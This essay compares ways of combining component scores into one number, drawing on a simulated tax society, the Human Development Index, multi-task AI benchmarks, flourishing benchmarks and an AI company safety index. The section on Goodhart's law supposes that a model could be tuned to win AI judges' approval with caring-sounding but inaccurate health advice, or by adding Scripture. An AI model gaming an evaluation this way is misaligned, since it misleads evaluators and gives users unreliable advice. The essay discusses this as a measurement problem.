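Comparing aggregation rules before choosing one is easiest in a simulation, where every component score is available. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) is a good test case. Montes and Sierra search for the norms that best serve two values in a small society that collects taxes, and report how each result scores on both values.

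### Four sets of norms for one society

The society has 200 agents, who start with random wealth between 0 and 100. In each round, agents pay a share of their wealth into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then goes back to them. Ten agents are evaders, who always try to skip the payment, and the other 190 always pay.

Four norms govern each round. The first sets a tax rate for each fifth of the population, from poorest to richest, and the second sets each fifth's share of the fund. The third sets the chance of catching an evader, up to one half, and the fourth sets the fine.

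Montes and Sierra define the two values by formulas that run from -1 to 1:

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders who are in the poorest fifth) − 1

The Gini index is the average gap in wealth between two agents, divided by twice the average wealth. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one agent has everything. The degree of alignment is the expected score of the final state, estimated from 500 simulated runs of ten rounds each. Scoring only the final state avoids a problem with Sierra's earlier measure, which averaged the changes along a path and so pushed equality scores towards zero on long paths.

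A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far, then looks for the norms with the highest score. Montes and Sierra ran it four times, each with a different target: equality, fairness, the product of the two alignment scores, and the lower of the two. They make the product negative when both scores are negative. The table also lists the mean and the lower score for each result, and includes a society with no norms for comparison.

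| Target of the search | Equality | Fairness | Mean | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | 0.34 | -0.28 | -0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Lower score | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| No norms | 0.34 | -0.59 | -0.13 | -0.59 | -0.22 |

The product norms have the highest mean, but the set with 0.74 on both values ranks first when each set is judged by the lower of its two scores. With a weighted mean, the fairness norms rank first if equality has less than about 0.31 of the weight, and the equality norms rank first if it has more than about 0.83. The product norms rank first almost everywhere in between. The set with 0.74 on both values leads only when equality's weight is between about 0.824 and 0.829, a range too narrow to be meaningful with scores rounded to two decimals.

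So an analyst can make any of three sets win by choosing the weight, and can make the fourth win by choosing a different rule. The ranking of religiosity and permissiveness in the European data similarly depended on p. People's stated weights also depend on how an analyst asks for them, so for a group with a weight near 0.31 or 0.83, a different questionnaire could change which tax system is chosen.

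### What the totals hide

If a government gives equality 0.9 of the weight, the equality norms score 0.83, which hides their poor result on fairness. Their fairness score of -0.28 means that only 36% of evaders end up in the poorest fifth, and in the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders become the richest agents in the society. A reader has less reason to look further at a score of 0.83 than at the mean of 0 in the earlier one-step tax example.

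The equality norms raise fairness by 0.31, even though its score remains negative. Without norms, fairness is -0.59, because about a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest fifth by chance. Equality, by contrast, already scores 0.34 without norms, because wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about one third. A norm that did nothing would therefore appear to promote equality.

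Subtracting the starting scores corrects for this. The ranking by mean stays the same, since every set of norms loses the same amount, but the ranking by lower score changes. The equality norms gain 0.61 on equality and 0.31 on fairness, while the fairness norms gain 0.26 on equality and 1.52 on fairness. The equality norms now rank higher because their smaller gain is 0.31, compared with 0.26 for the fairness norms, although the lower of their two original scores was much worse. A worst-off rule therefore has to specify whether it protects the value with the lowest score or the one that has improved least.

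A worse defect of the product is that it can fall when both values improve. The equality norms score higher than no norms on both values, but their product is lower, at -0.26 against -0.22. When fairness is negative and equality is positive, more equality makes the product more negative. With fairness at -0.28, cutting equality from 0.95 to 0.10 would raise the product from about -0.27 to -0.03. Montes and Sierra adjusted the formula for cases where both scores are negative, but not for this one. The product is also lower than either score when both lie between 0 and 1. A regulator with a threshold of 0.7 would approve the product norms on each value separately, at 0.71 and 0.88, but reject them on the product, at 0.66.

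No aggregation rule can correct a component score that measures the wrong thing. Montes and Sierra count a society as fair if its evaders are poor, regardless of what happens to everyone else. The poorest fifth has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so even a perfect fairness score leaves at least 30 law-abiding agents in that fifth. The fairness norms score 0.93 on fairness, but they return just 2% of the fund to the poorest fifth, which keeps both the evaders and the law-abiding agents there. Montes and Sierra observe that these norms impoverish many law-abiding agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the wealth range.

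### Compatibility and the credit due to each norm

Value compatibility is one of two tools Montes and Sierra offer for examining what a total score leaves out. A set of values is compatible to degree d under some norms if the norms' alignment with every value is at least d. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree -0.28 under the equality norms, 0.60 under the fairness norms and 0.71 under the product norms. The fourth search, which aimed to maximise this degree, reached 0.74.

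This applies the worst-off rule to values. Stating the result as a guarantee makes it easier to interpret than a mean, because "compatible to degree 0.6" means that neither value scores below 0.6. But the guarantee covers averages over many runs. If half the runs scored 1 on equality and -1 on fairness, and the other half the reverse, both values would average 0 and be compatible to that degree, although every run failed one of them completely. Taking the lower score in each run and then averaging would give -1. Montes and Sierra note that the two calculations differ, and they average each value's scores before taking the lower one.

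Maximising compatibility can also rule out good trade-offs. Moving from the fourth set of norms to the product norms would lower equality by 0.03 and raise fairness by 0.14, but the rule excludes this move because the lower of the two scores would fall. The degree of compatibility also doesn't describe what the society looks like. In the plotted run, the norms with the highest compatibility split the agents into two groups, one below a wealth of 50 and one above, with all the evaders in the poorer group. Some people would object to that split more than to a slightly wider spread of wealth without a gap.

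The other tool is the Shapley value, which divides the credit for a joint result among the parts that produced it. Suppose that catching evaders raises fairness by 0.2 on its own, a fine does nothing on its own because nobody gets caught, and the two together raise fairness by 0.6. The fine adds 0 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2. Catching evaders adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is 0.4. The two values sum to the whole gain of 0.6. With four norms, the average covers all 24 orders, and a norm not yet added keeps a neutral setting, such as a tax rate of zero.

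| | Equality norms | Fairness norms | Product norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Chance of catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Each column measures contributions to the target in its heading. The first column sums to 0.61, the gain in equality over a society with no norms, so the method credits the norms only for changes they cause. The columns also show the collateral harm. Under the fairness norms, how the fund is shared out contributes as much as the fine does, but the fine affects only evaders, while the shares affect everyone. A designer who saw this could limit how unequal the shares may be and rerun the search.

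But a Shapley value is itself an average, so it too can hide opposing effects. Tax rates get 0.00 under the product norms. Montes and Sierra point out that a zero proves a norm irrelevant only if adding a norm never lowers the score, and for the product norms it sometimes does. The defect in the product may be responsible. Taxes raise equality, which lowers the product while fairness is still negative and raises it once fairness is positive, so the two effects could cancel out.

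### How the Human Development Index changed its mean

Governments and newspapers have used composite scores for much longer than AI researchers have. The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations publishes, combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the formulas before and after a change in 2010:

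old HDI = (health + schooling + income) / 3

new HDI = (health × schooling × income)^(1/3)

The old formula is an arithmetic mean, so a gain in one component makes up for an equal loss in another. The new formula is a geometric mean, which penalises unevenness. A country with 0.5 on health, 0.4 on schooling and 0.2 on income scores 0.37 under the old formula and 0.34 under the new one. A country with 0.9 on all three scores 0.9 under both.

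The change made it easier for income to make up for a loss of health in the poorer country, even though it sounds like a modest improvement for anyone who thinks income shouldn't make up for bad health. Suppose that country's health score falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Under the old formula, its income score would have to rise by 0.05 to keep the HDI where it was. Under the new one, a rise of 0.022 is enough, because the formula depends on proportional changes and the country's income score is low to begin with. The country with 0.9 on everything would need a rise of 0.053 to make up for the same loss of health.

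In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) criticised the 2010 version of the index for greatly reducing the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, a change he expected most users to miss. He also criticised it for valuing extra schooling at many times its economic return. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* adds that the index's reports had never explicitly discussed how much income it treats as equivalent to a year of life, and that this amount was already low for poor countries before the 2010 changes lowered it further.

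An index with more reasonable trade-offs can produce less sensible rankings. Ravallion proposed an alternative to the HDI with trade-offs that he considered more reasonable. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* agrees about the trade-offs but finds that the HDI produces more sensible rankings, and develops an index that drops the assumptions responsible for both problems. Someone who checks only whether a score puts the right countries, or the right chatbots, on top could therefore miss that it values one component very strangely relative to the others.

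The change also affected reputations. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) held the data fixed and recalculated the index with each kind of mean. The switch alone substantially lowered the scores of low-HDI countries, which were disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa. The post replied to an earlier one on the same site, *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, which disputed that the index is biased against the continent by design. Both sides agreed that much of the region lags in important respects, but they disagreed about how much of the low score came from the formula. Comparing the formulas on the same data is the right way to find out.

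### Rankings that change for no good reason

AI developers usually compare models on benchmarks that combine many tasks. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Some benchmarks average the scores. Others use only the order of the models on each task and rank each model by how often it beats other models, which is a Borda count.

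Arrow's theorem applies directly to the second kind. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tasks rank three models.

| Tasks | Before | After a fourth model joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

With three models, Models 1 and 2 tie at ten wins each. Adding a fourth puts Model 2 ahead by 19 wins to 16, although the first three models rank in the same order on every task as before. Model 2 gains more wins because it beats the fourth model on all nine tasks, while Model 1 beats it on only six. (The paper prints 17 wins for Model 1, but Model 2 leads either way.)

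Zhang and Hardt then measured how much such irrelevant changes could disturb real benchmarks. For eleven benchmarks based on order, they took the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for the group whose addition would disturb the ranking most. In more than half of these benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of the ranking. For seven benchmarks based on averages, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones, which brings the models' scores on a task closer together but should preserve their order.

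The more the rankings of models differed from task to task, the less stable the overall ranking was. Among benchmarks based on averages, the correlation between these differences and instability was 0.96 by one measure and 0.77 by another. Among those based on rank order, it was 0.61 and 0.50. Instability was measured in worst cases that an algorithm searched for, so ordinary updates to a leaderboard would usually change the ranking less.

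Making some of a task's answers random affects an average score in the same way as lowering the task's weight. If half the answers become random, the gaps between models on that task shrink by half, just as they would if an analyst halved its weight. The overall ranking depends on the weights only when the tasks rank the models differently. OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six very different tasks, had one of the highest levels of disagreement between task rankings. Even when at least half of the answers to every task stayed correct, one model could move across 45% of the ranking.

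Alignment scores are probably on the unstable side of this trade-off. An evaluator adds privacy to a safety score because the systems might rank differently on privacy, and each value added for that reason gives the weights more influence over the result. Anyone can run these tests on their own scores with *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that followed from the research and supports a regularly updated comparison of benchmarks.

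### Two AI indices under other rules

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) scores language models on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Models answer 1,229 questions. Some have a correct answer, and others call for advice, which other AI models grade. The overall score is a geometric mean, which Hilliard and colleagues chose so that a strong performance in one area could not mask a weak one in another.

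A geometric mean penalizes a low component score heavily only when that score is close to zero, so it penalizes very little at the scores the models get. OpenAI's o3 ranked first of 28 models with 72 out of 100, despite scoring 43 on faith. The arithmetic mean of its seven component scores is 73.4, so using the geometric mean lowered its overall score by less than two points.

Ranking the models by their lowest score would prevent high scores on some dimensions from making up for low scores on others. But all 28 models score lowest on faith, so the other six dimensions would no longer affect the ranking. o3 would still be first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would rise from a three-way tie for seventh to second because it scores 42 on faith. The ranking would then depend on whether faith belongs in the index at all. The Harvard research behind the index treats religious community as a pathway to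 flourishing, not as a main component of it, and Hilliard and colleagues added the faith dimension themselves.

A score also depends on how its dimensions are interpreted. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models twice, with the same questions and the same way of combining scores. The AI judges applied general standards first and then Christian ones, and the average fell from 78 to 61. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 tied for first place with 85 by the general standards, but tied for eighth with 63 by the Christian ones. A version of Qwen3 led the Christian ranking with 70. A chatbot that recommended forgiving a friend for one's own peace of mind would do well by the general standards and badly by the Christian ones.

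Companies also receive composite scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine of them in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. Seven experts shared the grading, and the overall score is a plain average of the domain scores. The index publishes only letter grades for the domains, so the table converts them to numbers using the index's own scale, on which a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0.

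| Company | Published score | Mean of the letter grades | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | F |

If companies are ranked by their lowest grade, Anthropic and OpenAI tie, and so do the last six companies. Every company's existential safety grade is its lowest, although some have other grades just as low. Someone who thinks extreme risks outweigh everything else might want this ranking, and would find a C+ for Anthropic far too generous. But the ranking would be useless to someone who wanted to encourage Meta to do better than Mistral. A geometric mean would also give each of the last six companies a 0.

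However, no weights on the letter grades can reverse the published order of the top three companies or move a lower-ranked company above them. Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as high as that of every company below it. Differences finer than the letter grades could change this order only if nearly all the weight went to risk assessment, where the index reports that OpenAI leads by a margin too small to show in the grades.

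The order below the top three is more fragile. Alibaba Cloud has a better grade than Meta for current harms and would overtake it if that domain had about 39% of the weight and the other five shared the rest equally. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud disappears when the scores are recalculated from the letter grades. In the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of one another. Alibaba Cloud has since risen from eighth to sixth even though its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87, so reporting only its rank would hide the decline.

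### When a score becomes a target

A score that describes a system well may stop doing so once somebody tries to raise it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The tax society is a small example. Optimizing for fairness raised the share of evaders in the poorest fifth from about 20% to about 96%, but the methods used also impoverished people who had done nothing wrong. The formula left those people out, so harm to them did not lower the score.

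Results from the flourishing benchmark suggest that a target could reward highly rated health advice from a model with little factual knowledge of health. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, answered 23% of the factual health questions correctly, when guessing among the four options would get about 25%. Yet the AI judges gave its health advice 88 out of 100, close to the 92 they gave o3, which answered 78% of the factual questions correctly. Llama's combined health score was 54.

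The judges seem to have rewarded advice that sounded caring and practical without checking well enough whether it was true. A developer who trained a model to do well on this benchmark, and looked mainly at the judges' scores, would have little reason to teach it medicine, though nobody has shown that any developer has trained a model this way. In Skytland and colleagues' version, explicit engagement with Scripture also counts as a sign of alignment, so a model might gain points by adding a verse to the same advice.

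Companies can also improve their safety grades without becoming safer. The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on public documents and acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for example, receives a reasonable score, but according to the index, the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. If companies respond to the index by publishing better policies, grades will rise whether or not employees feel able to speak up.

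Skytland and colleagues withhold each model's component scores from the public to stop developers from tuning models to them, but give the details to vetted researchers on request. Readers of the 2025 tables could discover that o3's faith score barely affected its total and that the judges overrated a model that was guessing. Readers who have only the 2026 totals can't find such problems. Keeping some of the questions secret and replacing them regularly seems like better protection, because developers can't easily train on questions they haven't seen, and readers could still have the component scores.

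### The case for one number

People who have to choose a model still need a ranking. A hospital buying one chatbot has to pick one model from the Pareto front. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that ranks models by their average score on six tests for high-risk behaviour. A busy buyer can use that ranking immediately. Without the average, the buyer would still have to weigh the six tests, and would probably do so less consistently.

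Separate scores also make it easy to cite results selectively. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could advertise that they beat Meta on current harms, even though Meta beats them on almost everything else. With enough components, nearly every company scores higher than some competitor on at least one. A total that the evaluator defined in advance prevents this. It also attracts attention. The Future of Life Institute wants to make companies' practices comparable so that their reputations depend on them, and a headline grade does this better than a 37-row table of indicators.

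These are good reasons to publish a total, but not to publish it alone. An evaluator can first remove the options that no reasonable rule would choose. In the flourishing benchmark, this leaves only six of the 28 models, those on the Pareto front of the rounded scores. One of them, o3-mini, has the best score for happiness but only 43 for character, so the evaluator still needs judgement to choose among the six. Next, the evaluator can set minimum levels for values that nobody should trade away, and use a weighted total only for the options that pass. A hospital might require a certain accuracy on medical questions before it considers how kind the advice sounds, which would exclude Llama 3.2 1B.

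The evaluator should report the total with the component scores, the weights and the baseline for measuring improvement. It would also help to state the trade-offs in ordinary units, because many people who can't judge a weight of 0.4 can judge whether ten more false alarms are worth reaching one more teenager in time. If the evaluator fixes the rule for combining scores before seeing the results, readers needn't worry that she chose it to produce a particular winner.

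She can then report which parts of the ranking stay the same under other defensible rules. For the safety index, she would present the first three places as firm and the middle places as roughly level. For the tax society, she could say that the product norms score highest when equality has a weight between about 0.31 and 0.82, and that a government most concerned about the worse-served value should prefer the norms that score 0.74 on both. She would also have to mention the law-abiding agents at the bottom, because none of the scores counts them.
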